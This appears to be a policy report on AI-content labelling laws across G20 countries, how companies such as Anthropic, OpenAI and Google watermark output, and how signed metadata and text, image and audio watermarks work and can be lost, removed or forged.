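On 20 March 2026 Indicator reported that the UK government was considering a mandate for AI labels. It has not proposed one, so companies in Britain have no general labelling duty to prepare for. The government had raised the question in a consultation that opened in December 2024, mainly in the context of a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over the use of copyrighted work as training data. That dispute keeps labelling on the agenda but may also delay it, since ministers have reason to settle labelling and training data together.

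Brazil had gone further by the end of 2025. In December 2024 its Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, that would require synthetic content to carry an identifier so people can verify where it came from. The bill also needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies, which had not passed it a year later because deputies disagreed over the wider bill, including its rules on copyright and high-risk systems. Since 2024 Brazil's electoral court has required labels on AI content in election campaigns and banned deepfakes of candidates. This duty is too narrow to count towards the legal norm, but it has given Brazilian parties and platforms some practice with labelling.

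Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a larger bill that lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025. The government had suggested amending the act so that people could identify the output of general-purpose AI systems, either unaided or with free software. Canada still has a voluntary code from 2023, whose signatories promise to work on watermarks and similar methods.

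In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, one of which would have required organisations to tell people about AI-generated content. In its national AI plan of December 2025, it chose to rely on existing laws instead, alongside voluntary guidance on labelling. Japan never planned such a mandate. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets no penalties for companies, and the government's guidelines for business encourage labelling but do not require it.

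In 2025, Indonesian officials discussed requiring watermarks while the government worked on presidential regulations about AI ethics and a national roadmap. A presidential regulation does not need a vote in parliament, so Indonesia could move as quickly as India did. By the end of 2025, individual legislators in Argentina, Mexico, Russia and Turkey had introduced labelling bills, but bills from individual legislators are common and few become law.

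### The G20 count

In the table below, a duty counts as formally proposed if the government has published a draft of it or one chamber of the legislature has passed it. A bill from an individual member does not count.

| Country | General labelling duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China | In force | Labelling Measures, since September 2025 |
| France | In force | EU AI Act, since August 2026 |
| Germany | In force | EU AI Act, since August 2026 |
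| Italy | In force | EU AI Act, since August 2026 |
| India | In force | Amended IT Rules, since February 2026 |
| South Korea | In force | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 |
| Brazil | Formally proposed | Bill 2338, passed by the Senate |
| United Kingdom | None | Government considered a duty in March 2026 |
| United States | None | State laws only |
| Indonesia | None | Officials have discussed watermarks |
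| Argentina | None | Individual members' bills |
| Mexico | None | Individual members' bills |
| Russia | None | Individual members' bills |
| Turkey | None | Individual members' bills |
| Australia | None | Voluntary guidance |
| Canada | None | Voluntary code |
| Japan | None | Voluntary guidelines |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Voluntary guidelines |
| South Africa | None | No binding AI statute |

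The entries for Brazil and every country listed below the United States are current to the end of 2025. If any of these countries has adopted a labelling duty since then, the total is higher than shown here.

On this evidence, six countries count towards the legal norm, which needs six more. Five of them clearly have a duty backed by some sanction. The sixth is South Korea, which someone could leave out on the ground that a duty doesn't take effect until fines do. It counts here because its Act has bound companies since January, and the threshold requires only that a duty be in force. India, one of the five, is also open to argument. Its definition covers people and events but not places, so a realistic AI picture of an invented village might be exempt if nothing is happening in it. But most pictures that could do harm show a person or an event, so it would be unreasonable to exclude India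 over this gap. A strict judge who rejected both countries would count four.

Vietnam's law adds nothing to the total because the country is not in the G20.

Brazil is the most likely to adopt a mandate next. Its Senate has approved a bill, which under the rules of the Chamber of Deputies survives the change of legislature in February 2027. The main risk is that deputies weaken or remove the provision on synthetic content while debating the rest of the bill. The United Kingdom is second, since its government has a large majority and could pass a mandate before the next general election, due by August 2029, but it has been slow to legislate on AI. Indonesia is third, mostly because it could act by regulation.

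If all three adopted a general duty, the total would be nine. The remaining three would have to come from ten countries that include the United States, where a federal duty is unlikely before 2029, and Australia, Canada and Japan, whose governments have recently chosen voluntary measures. Turkey and Russia are more plausible candidates, because both already regulate online content heavily and could add a labelling duty to existing internet law. India went from a draft to a rule in force in less than four months, so it is possible for six more countries to adopt a duty by the end of 2028, but nearly every government now hesitating would have to decide in favour of one within two years.

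## How labelling rules cross borders

A labelling law can affect countries that never passed one. Companies may find it simpler to mark everything they generate than to sort their users by country. Legislatures copy each other's laws, standards bodies settle on file formats that products then use everywhere, and international organisations recommend measures that governments may adopt. Company practice and file formats matter mostly for the practical norm, because marking pictures for users in Ohio does not increase the number of G20 countries with a labelling duty.

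In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. She distinguishes this from other governments passing EU-style laws. Companies that already follow the EU rules sometimes encourage such laws because they want their local rivals to bear the same cost.

### What companies do outside the EU

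Anthropic is the clearest case of a company applying an EU rule everywhere. It watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It is still evaluating other approaches but had not found one it preferred by early December. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still promises marks wherever the company offers Claude, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and lists older models that now carry them too.

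OpenAI took the opposite approach to the same law. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that in October 2026 the company began watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but only for users in the EU. Businesses that use its models through the programming interface can opt in to the watermark anywhere in the world. OpenAI said, "We are not making text watermarking a global default at launch," and has not said whether it ever will.

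Google's approach appears to be closer to Anthropic's. According to a correction in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, text from the Gemini API carries Google's SynthID watermark. The correction doesn't mention any regional limit.

The companies differ much less in how they label pictures and sound. The customer guide *EU AI Act* describes OpenAI's content as coming with C2PA metadata or SynthID watermarks and gives no regional limit. Google puts both on the images, videos and songs that people make with Gemini. Meta attaches C2PA metadata, according to InfoQ (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 now watermarks your AI content* reports that Microsoft embeds details such as the model and creation time in the metadata of AI images from Microsoft 365, even where a customer has turned off visible marks, and that it was working on the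 same for audio and video.

In August 2026 Google let users hide the visible mark on Gemini's pictures, videos and songs, "except in countries where it's required by law to keep them", according to a Google vice-president quoted by Thurrott (2026). The hidden marks stay on. Microsoft likewise lets users decide whether images carry a visible mark, and lets the customer's IT administrator decide for video and audio. Together with ByteDance's practice of selling unlabelled copies, these policies are good evidence that hidden marks cross borders and visible ones mostly don't.

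The EU isn't responsible for all of the hidden marks, though. Google launched SynthID for images in 2023 and OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to its images in February 2024, soon after both made promises to the White House and long before the EU's duty applied. The EU's influence is easiest to see in text. Google was already watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text only when the law required it. Text doesn't count towards the practical norm, however. For images, the EU's main contribution may be to stop companies from abandoning the marks they were already using.

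### Bradford's conditions

Bradford sets five conditions for a Brussels effect. The EU must have a large market, be able to enforce its rules, and have stricter rules than other places. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. And companies must find it impractical to make one version of their product for Europe and another for everybody else.

The EU's market of about 450 million people is too big for a leading provider to give up lightly. Its enforcement powers are adequate on paper, and they seem to have worked as a threat, since Anthropic announced its watermark before the AI Office could fine anyone for omitting one from an older model. Companies can't avoid the rules by moving their headquarters. As whyaiman points out in *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*, the AI Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if it sells there or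 its system's output is used there.

The EU is stricter than California on hidden marks because it includes text. According to PPC Land, the EU's Code of Practice calls for at least two layers of marking on images, audio and video, and a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A provider that meets those terms should satisfy most other countries' rules on hidden marks. But China and India are stricter than the EU on visible labels. A company could comply fully with EU rules and still break Indian law, so the EU has no visible-label standard worth exporting.

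The last condition is decisive, and OpenAI's choice suggests that text marking fails it. Commenting on Anthropic's plan, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka noted that a provider adds this kind of watermark while the model is running, without retraining it, so Anthropic could in principle mark Claude's text only for users in Europe. Someone replied that text crosses borders. Anthropic can't know where people will read what Claude writes, so marking all of it is the only reliable way to comply.

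A consultant in Ohio might use ChatGPT to write a report and email it to a client in Lyon. OpenAI puts no watermark on the text by default, even though someone in the EU will read it. If the AI Office decides that leaving such text unmarked breaks the AI Act, OpenAI will have to mark far more text outside Europe, and Anthropic's approach will look prudent. If the Office accepts the practice, every other provider will know how to limit its marks to one region. No authority has ruled yet, and a ruling will affect the spread of hidden marks more than another country's law would.

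A regional switch for image labels would be just as easy to build, but there is less reason to want one. Adding a signed note to an image file costs very little, and few users notice it.

### Copied laws

Legislatures outside the EU have borrowed from the AI Act, but this has not yet added any country to the G20 count. Neither Vietnam, the closest imitator, nor Kazakhstan is a G20 member. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 requires synthetic content to carry both a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can perceive. Of the six countries in the count, three are EU members. China and India wrote their own rules, and South Korea adopted the EU's idea of extra duties for riskier AI but designed a different labelling duty.

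If Brazil passed its stalled bill, which sorts systems by risk as the EU's AI Act does, it would be the first real case of a G20 country copying the Act. But copying the whole Act ties labels to more contentious rules, so a government that wants labels quickly would do better to amend an existing regulation, as India did.

### Standards and recommendations

A common file format can spread without legislation. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was turning the C2PA specification into an international standard, ISO 22144. It had published a related standard, JPEG Trust, that January. ISO standards are voluntary, but governments are generally expected under World Trade Organization rules to base technical requirements for goods on an international standard where a suitable one exists. This would help the format spread more in cameras and phones than in website image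 generators, which are services.

European standardisation has contributed little. The European Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk AI systems, not marking. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission hasn't identified any single marking technique that meets the Act's requirements by itself. The Commission did plan two task forces for signatories of the Code from September 2026, partly to share methods.

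PPC Land reports that the next deadline is 2 February 2027, by which the Code requires interoperable detection, and that Google plans to meet it with SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) says Google has partnered with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI on the watermark. Apple and ElevenLabs were not on the November list of the Code's signatories, so Google's watermark may spread to firms that have made no commitment to the Commission.

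Text watermarks that use the same method can still need separate detectors. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's, but Anthropic uses its own key, and Google's detector can't read the watermark without it. OpenAI has built a different system, textGrain. A teacher in Madrid who wanted to check an essay for all three companies' watermarks would need access to three detectors, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently restrict theirs to approved organisations.

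International bodies have recommended labelling for years. In a code of conduct agreed in October 2023, the G7 governments asked AI developers to adopt watermarks or similar techniques where feasible. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly encouraged watermarking and labelling in an American-led resolution adopted without a vote. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, open for signature since September 2024, goes further by requiring countries that ratify it to have transparency requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content, though each country decides what those should be.

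The G7's record shows that a recommendation does little alone. Japan led the work on the code of conduct and still relies on voluntary guidelines. Only three of the seven countries, France, Germany and Italy, have a general labelling duty at home, and it came from the EU. Recommendations probably help a minister who already wants a law and needs to show that it is respectable.

### What could stop the spread

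American trade pressure is the most serious threat to the legal norm. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies, and in August he threatened tariffs on countries that kept such rules. This pressure can work quickly, as it did in June 2025, when Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

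So far American pressure has targeted digital taxes and the regulation of large platforms, and no government is known to have dropped a labelling duty because of it. The EU delayed marking for older generators by four months but kept it. Washington would also find it awkward to oppose labels, since California requires marks and the companies already apply them. A labelling duty is at greater risk when it is part of a wider AI or platform law. Brazil is again the example to watch, because in July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into its policies, including those on digital trade. Britain, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Indonesia all have a lot to lose in a dispute with the United States, and the legal norm is hard to reach without some of them.

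Differences in metadata format add cost but don't prevent compliance, because one file can carry China's metadata fields and provider codes, the unique identifier India wants, and C2PA's signed records. Visible labels are harder to combine. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warns of "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that would overwhelm people, and Massin makes much the same complaint for Google. Both companies have an obvious interest in fewer rules, but they are right that three notices on one picture would be worse than one.

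User complaints give companies a reason to limit marks to the countries that require them. *見えない透かし、消せない疑問 Claudeの透明性対応が波紋* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, described an eruption of opposition when Anthropic announced its watermark. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, some users worried about how others would interpret a mark on work that Claude had only edited, translated or formatted. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press officer who writes a release herself, asks Claude to tidy it, and ends up with a watermarked document. Anthropic replies that a light proofread leaves too few of Claude's own words for the mark to register, but that a translation is marked throughout.

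A company could lose customers over these complaints. In an earlier OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Search Engine Journal. Survey answers are a poor guide to whether people will leave, but users outside the EU who dislike marked text can now switch to ChatGPT, whose text is unmarked there by default. If Anthropic finds that it is losing users in America to OpenAI, it will have a strong reason to find its "durable way" to limit the mark. Worldwide text marking by more than a few providers is therefore unlikely to last unless the AI Office insists on it. Marks on pictures are more likely to last, since employers and teachers are unlikely to hold a photograph's metadata against anyone.

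### How quickly earlier rules spread

Three older kinds of rule give an idea of how long a rule takes to spread from six G20 countries to twelve. Data protection laws govern what companies may do with personal information. Anti-spam laws require senders of commercial email to get consent or let people opt out. Labels on genetically modified (GM) food are the closest match because, like a general AI label, they tell people how something was made, not whether it is harmful.

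The EU's duty brought the number of countries with mandatory labelling to six in August 2026. The judging dates at the end of 2028 and 2030 come about 2.4 and 4.4 years later, so the table shows how far each older rule had spread after the same intervals. It covers the same 19 countries, counts EU members separately, and includes only national rules that bind private companies generally.

| Rule | Sixth country | Total after 2.4 years | Total after 4.4 years | Twelfth country |
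|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 2001 | 7 | 8 | 2016 (Turkey) |
| Anti-spam | 2004 | 10 | 11 | 2014 (Canada) |
| GM food labels | 2001 | 9 | 11 | 2010 (Turkey) |

None of the three reached twelve within 4.4 years. Anti-spam laws and GM labels spread quickly at first, then stalled at eleven because the governments that wanted them had already acted and the rest were in no hurry.

In each row, 13 countries had yet to act, the same number that have no labelling duty today. Across the three rows, 8 of 39 (about 21%) had acted after the shorter interval and 12 of 39 (about 31%) after the longer one. These rates allow a rough projection. If they held for today's 13 countries, the total number of countries with a duty would be between eight and nine at the end of 2028 and ten at the end of 2030. If each country decided independently, the chance of reaching twelve would be about 3% by the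 first date and 18% by the second.

The spread of privacy laws after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018 supports a more hopeful estimate. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who tracks these laws, counted 120 countries with a data privacy law in early 2017 and 172 in early 2025. Seven of the G20's 19 countries had no general privacy law when the GDPR began to apply. South Africa and Brazil brought one into force within 2.4 years of that date, and China and Indonesia did so within 4.4 years. If the 13 G20 countries that now lack a labelling rule brought one into force at the same rate, the total with a rule would be nearly ten by the end of 2028 and between thirteen and fourteen by the end of 2030. The same method gives a 14% chance of at least twelve by the end of 2028 and an 86% chance by the end of 2030.

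That last figure is much too high. It depends on four decisions by seven governments, some of which were already working on privacy laws before the GDPR. South Africa's parliament, for example, passed its law in 2013. The EU also lets countries with strong enough privacy law receive Europeans' personal data freely, and it offers no comparable reward for labelling AI output.

The counts in the table also depend on judgement. If the anti-spam count included a clause in Mexico's general consumer law, it would rise from six to twelve in about three years. So would the GM labelling count if it included a rule that Indonesia adopted in 1999 but didn't put into practice for years. With both changes, two of the three precedents would meet the 2030 deadline, though not the 2028 one. That is a reason for caution, because the AI labelling count is similarly generous in including South Korea, which isn't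 collecting fines.

Together, the precedents suggest about a 5% chance that twelve countries will require labelling by the end of 2028, and about a 25% chance by the end of 2030. These estimates give more weight to the table, because Brazil is the only one of the 13 with a formal proposal on record.

### Adoption and obedience

The precedents are less encouraging about compliance. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements drawn from European law. The sites had responded to the GDPR mostly with pop-ups that steered people towards agreeing. A labelling rule that lets companies decide what counts as "prominent" encourages the same response.

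Large companies have mostly followed anti-spam laws, while the worst senders have ignored them. When the US Federal Trade Commission tested 100 large online retailers in 2005, 89% honoured every request to stop sending email. Because of the worst senders, spam still made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024, by the security company Kaspersky's estimate. AI labelling will probably follow the same pattern, with large providers marking nearly all their output and fraudsters marking none.

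Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère observed in 2003 that food companies in Europe and Japan had replaced GM ingredients to avoid labelling them, so shoppers rarely saw a GM label. An advertiser who fears an AI label could similarly hire a photographer, but AI images are so much cheaper for most people who post pictures that few will give them up.

### Where the comparison fails

Labelling AI output is easier to legislate than data protection, which usually needs a new regulator and changes the way nearly every business works. India took less than four months to make its labelling rules. The largest providers already mark their pictures, so they would have to change little to comply with a new law. A frightening deepfake, in an election or a bank run, could also prompt several governments to legislate at once. The calculation above assumes that governments decide independently, so it understates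 the chance of this happening.

Other differences suggest that AI labelling rules will spread less easily. Privacy and GM food both had determined campaigners and, in Europe, a public that cared. AI labels are popular but rarely anyone's first demand. The thirteen remaining countries also include the United States, home to most of the leading providers, and the history of GM food suggests that producer countries may be slow to adopt such rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina grew most of the world's GM crops and in 2003 took the EU to the World Trade Organization over its restrictions on them. Canada and Argentina still don't require GM labels, and the United States made them compulsory only in 2022, more than two decades after Europe.

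## How AI output is marked and how marks are lost

A mark helps a viewer only if it is still there when someone checks for it. In the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), experts compared techniques for text, audio, and images and video. None of them found a technique that meets all the AI Act's standards on its own, and all recommended combining several, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

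| Technique | What it usually survives | What usually destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying the whole file unchanged | Screenshots, re-saving, format conversion, copying text out of a document |
| Image or video watermark | Screenshots, resizing, moderate cropping and compression | Heavy cropping or compression, redrawing by another AI model |
| Audio watermark | Common compression, if the designers planned for it | Playing the sound aloud and recording it again |
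| Text watermark | Copying and pasting, light editing | Translation, paraphrase, heavy rewriting |
| Provider's log or fingerprint | All of the above, if the content stays similar | Deleting the record, or changing the content a great deal |

### Signed metadata

When a generator makes the picture of the flooded market square, it can attach a signed record in three steps:

1. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
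2. It writes the hash into a record, along with the name of the system, the time and a statement that AI generated the picture.
3. The provider signs the record with a private key that nobody else holds.

Anyone can then check the file with the provider's public key. The checking tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted companies. If everything matches, neither the picture nor the record has changed since the provider signed it. Nobody can realistically fake that result without the private key, so signed metadata is the most reliable mark as long as it stays with the file. Anthropic offers a free tool that checks the signed records on files made with Claude.

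A C2PA record can have a valid signature and still be false. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, points out that the standard does not require anyone to verify the facts in the record, so a dishonest signer can sign a false statement. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photograph of an AI picture on a screen. Fritz also criticises the standard for letting signatures pass when the signer's certificate has expired or been revoked, which matters if the signing key has been stolen.

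A signature is hard to fake because it must match the file exactly, but this also makes it easy to lose. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* that ordinary compression, added noise or a change of format breaks the link between a recording and its signed record. Text loses its signature even more easily, because copying a paragraph out of a signed PDF copies only the words. C2PA records also often exceed 10 kilobytes and can be bigger than the picture they describe, which gives websites a reason to discard them. SEAL, a simpler rival format, typically needs less than half a kilobyte.

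Unsigned metadata is easier to add but is much weaker evidence, because anyone can edit it. Somebody could delete the AI label from a fake, or add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

### Watermarks in pictures, video and sound

One common way to watermark images uses two neural networks trained together. The first makes tiny changes across a finished picture, and the second learns to detect them. During training, software crops, blurs and compresses the marked picture before the second network receives it, so the networks learn a pattern that survives such treatment.

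Other designs mark the picture while the generator is making it. Many generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into an image. The provider can use a secret key to choose noise with a particular pattern. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise and checks it for the pattern.

If a detector finds the mark, the picture has almost certainly passed through that provider's system. The result doesn't show how much of the picture AI made, so it can't distinguish a retouched photograph from a generated picture of a flood that never happened. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may be a genuine photograph, another company's output, or a marked picture whose mark can no longer be detected.

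Published tests suggest that image watermarks survive ordinary editing well but are vulnerable to deliberate removal. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues reported that their Stable Signature watermark identified generated images with over 90% accuracy even after the images were cropped to a tenth of their original area. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked several leading watermarks, and the best detection rate fell to 43%. Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported in 2025 that the winning team in a removal contest at the NeurIPS research conference erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little effect on image quality.

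Those attacks targeted academic designs, and commercial ones may resist attack better or worse. Fritz wrote in October 2025 that Google had published too little about its SynthID image watermark for outsiders to judge it. He also found no common set of tests and almost no experience of attacks on watermarks in everyday use. The best practical evidence is still Indicator's August test, in which nearly all the companies' detectors failed.

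Watermarking video takes a lot of computation, since even a short clip contains hundreds of frames. Meta's open-source VideoSeal reduces the work by marking one frame in every few and spreading the mark to those in between. It withstands compression and moderate distortion, but Fritz reports that heavy compression combined with a change of shape still defeats many video watermarks. Most tests use short clips, so there is less evidence about feature films or long livestreams.

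Audio marks have been measured in more detail. Serra and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which an older method, Audiowmark, misread about 3% of the hidden bits in untouched recordings and 14% after common changes. WavMark, a neural network trained to expect such changes, misread about 0.5% under similar conditions. A mark with 14% of its bits misread may still be detectable, because about 110 bits of a 128-bit message would be right, compared with 64 by chance. But the errors could garble a serial number someone wanted to look up.

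An audio watermark can become undetectable when someone plays a fake recording through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, because of echo, background noise and the limits of both devices. Tests in 2025 found this weakness in every available audio watermark they covered. The provider could make the watermark stronger, but past some point listeners would hear it.

### Keyed word choice in text

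A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do equally well. SynthID-Text, the Google method that Claude uses in a modified form, hides its mark in those choices. Other developers can also use the method through a popular open-source software library, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

The method runs a knockout tournament to choose each token. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A secret key and the few preceding words together determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, the method pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair, choosing at random if they tie. This reduces the eight candidates to four, then two, then one, which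 the model writes.

The words the key favours change with the words that precede them. In Anthropic's example of a sentence about cold weather, "overcast" may be chosen on one occasion and "grey" on the next. "Nubilous" is hardly ever chosen, because the model hardly ever draws it as a candidate.

A detector with the key recomputes the 0s and 1s and counts them. Suppose there is only one round, with two candidates. In text written without the key, each token is equally likely to have a 0 or a 1, so a passage of 200 tokens should score about 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores usually stray from that average, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or √50. If the passage scores 130, the calculation is:

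z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The passage is 4.2 standard deviations above the average. An unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 times.

Those are good odds for a teacher checking one essay. But if people ran a billion checks on unmarked texts, about 11,000 would be false alarms. Raising the threshold from 130 to 143 would reduce that to about one, but the detector would then miss the marked passage that scored 130.

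The same arithmetic shows why some texts are hard to mark. If the two candidates are different words, at least one of them has a 1 three times out of four, so the chosen token has a 75% chance of a 1. If both candidates are the same word, the chance stays at 50%. Free prose in which the candidates differ 60% of the time therefore averages 65%, or 130 out of 200. Other passages do worse:

| Passage | Unmarked average | Expected score | z | Chance of that score without a mark |
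|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of free prose | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 50 tokens of the same prose | 25 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 200 tokens of factual text, where candidates differ 20% of the time | 100 | 110 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 |
| 200 tokens by a person, of which the AI chose 20 | 100 | 103 | 0.4 | 1 in 3 |

After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" can follow, so there is no choice of words in which to hide a watermark. Computer code has the same problem, except in places such as comments, where the wording is free. Real systems run more rounds and so get more evidence from each token, but they still need a long enough text and some freedom in wording.

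A high score shows that Claude probably chose many of the words, but not whose ideas they express or whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A low score can mean that a person wrote the text, that another company's model wrote it, or that somebody reworded Claude's text. Anthropic also says that several older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

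### How much editing a text mark survives

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, written for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) tested six text watermarks on two small language models. The watermarks belong to an older family of methods, red/green watermarking, which makes a secret set of "green" words more likely each time the model picks a word. He set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The table gives the share of marked texts the detectors caught, from the weakest watermark to the strongest.

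| Test | OPT 1.3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 96–100% | 96–100% |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 85–96% | 83–96% |
| Half the words replaced with synonyms | 56–99.5% | 48–90% |

These results are encouraging for ordinary editing, since few people replace half the words in a text they have just generated. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean ten million false alarms in a billion checks of human writing. Puccetti notes that a busy provider may want no more than one false alarm in a million checks, and the detectors would then catch fewer marked texts. He also left SynthID-Text out of these tests, so the figures are only a rough guide to Claude or Gemini.

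Unigram, the watermark that best survived synonym substitution, favours the same words throughout a text, so changing one word does not affect how the detector scores the next. SynthID-Text's key also depends on the preceding words, so one edit can spoil the evidence from several tokens. However, Unigram's fixed list of favoured words is easier for an outsider to work out and imitate.

Forging marks may be worse than removing them, because a false mark can harm someone who never used AI. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites a 2024 ETH Zurich study in which researchers learned to remove text watermarks and to forge them on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50, against methods that experts had considered secure. A student accused of cheating could reasonably cite that result.

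A watermark that survives small edits can make one kind of forgery easier. Somebody can insert the word "not" into a chatbot's medical advice, and the dangerous sentence will still appear to come from the provider. A digital signature would expose the change, but the forger can leave the signature out. Puccetti therefore concludes that combining a watermark with signed metadata helps but does not fully remove the weaknesses of either.

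Raschka points out that people who try to remove a text mark without the key don't know which words carry the signal, so they have to change many of them and may make the text worse. That will deter a student who likes the essay as it is, but not someone producing spam.

### Logs, fingerprints and guesses

Logging and fingerprinting do not change the output. For text, the provider can store everything its system writes and later search for passages similar to the one in question. For pictures and sound, it can store a fingerprint, a compact summary of distinctive features. An audio fingerprint might record the pattern of the loudest frequencies over time, which often remains recognisable after compression or added background noise.

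A match in a provider's logs shows that its system produced something very similar. It is weaker evidence that the system was the author, since a user may have pasted in her own article and asked the chatbot to repeat it. A search covers only one provider's records, so finding no match doesn't rule out another provider's system. Still, Puccetti rates logging as more resistant to editing than watermarks, and it works on factual text that a watermark can barely mark.

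Privacy is the main objection to logging. A complete log contains every response a chatbot has given its users, including medical and legal advice, and EU law gives people a right to have personal data deleted. To check a text, outsiders must also either send it to the provider or get access to the log. Fingerprints reveal less than full copies, but Puccetti found little research on making them for text. Logs are therefore better suited to backing up other marks than to replacing them.

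Detection software such as Pangram looks for features typical of AI output, like frequently used phrases in text or regular pixel patterns in pictures. It can therefore check content that has no mark or log, but its result is an informed guess. Fritz reports accuracy of 80% to 99% in controlled tests and much weaker performance on output from generators new to the software.

### Does marking make writing worse?

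When Anthropic announced its watermark, critics argued that anything that influences a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. The criticism has some merit for methods such as red/green watermarking, which makes certain words more likely for reasons unrelated to meaning and so can lead the model to choose a slightly worse word.

The argument is much weaker against SynthID-Text. In the one-round example, the model draws both candidates from its normal probabilities, and each is equally likely to win until somebody picks a key. Averaged over all possible keys, every word therefore keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

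Experiments support the theory. In a trial of about 20 million Gemini responses to real users, Google marked some of the answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often people gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic says its tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Both companies have an interest in that result, but Puccetti, who works for neither, also considers the effect of text watermarks mild and imperceptible to readers.

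These tests can't rule out every drawback. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of a poem, and rating answers one at a time would not reveal a loss of variety across many answers. Fritz describes that problem in Gaussian Shading, a watermark for pictures. Each picture looks normal, but the pictures vary less as a group because the provider uses the same key for all of them. A fixed key could have a similar effect on text if thousands of people asked a model for the same story.

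The strongest case that watermarking reduces quality concerns very short passages. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's Code, said that quality suffers only in such passages. She and her colleagues discussed the Code's 200-token limit with major providers. United Nations University gives a different reason for the limit, which is that short texts contain too little signal. The two explanations are connected, because a provider would have to distort the choice of words much more to make a mark detectable in a 30-word answer. On present evidence, watermarking does not noticeably reduce the quality of longer text.

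### Why no mark is permanent, and what the law can still ask

Some limits on watermarking are mathematical, so no future technique will remove them. If a question has only one acceptable answer, as "What is 2 + 2?" does, a model can't change the answer to add a mark without making it wrong.

Watermarks can be removed even from texts and pictures that have room for one. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark without knowing the key, under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a version is still good and to make small changes that usually keep it good. Many such changes will eventually produce a version of similar quality that is unrelated to the provider's key. Keeping the watermarking method secret doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to understand it.

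The proof is sound, but its assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested them on text in 2025. Software often misjudged whether an edit had damaged the text, and traces of the original remained after hundreds of changes. The automated attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% counting only cases where people judged the resulting text still good. This shows that one general attack is weaker than the theory suggests. Attacks aimed at a particular watermark can succeed much more often, as the image results show.

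The AI Act requires only what is feasible at the current state of the art, so it avoids the serious problem that the theorem would pose for a law requiring permanent marks. A company can't use the theorem to justify leaving its output unmarked, because marks that survive ordinary handling already exist. A regulator also can't treat every successful removal as proof of a breach. If techniques improve, providers will have to do more, even if the law isn't amended.

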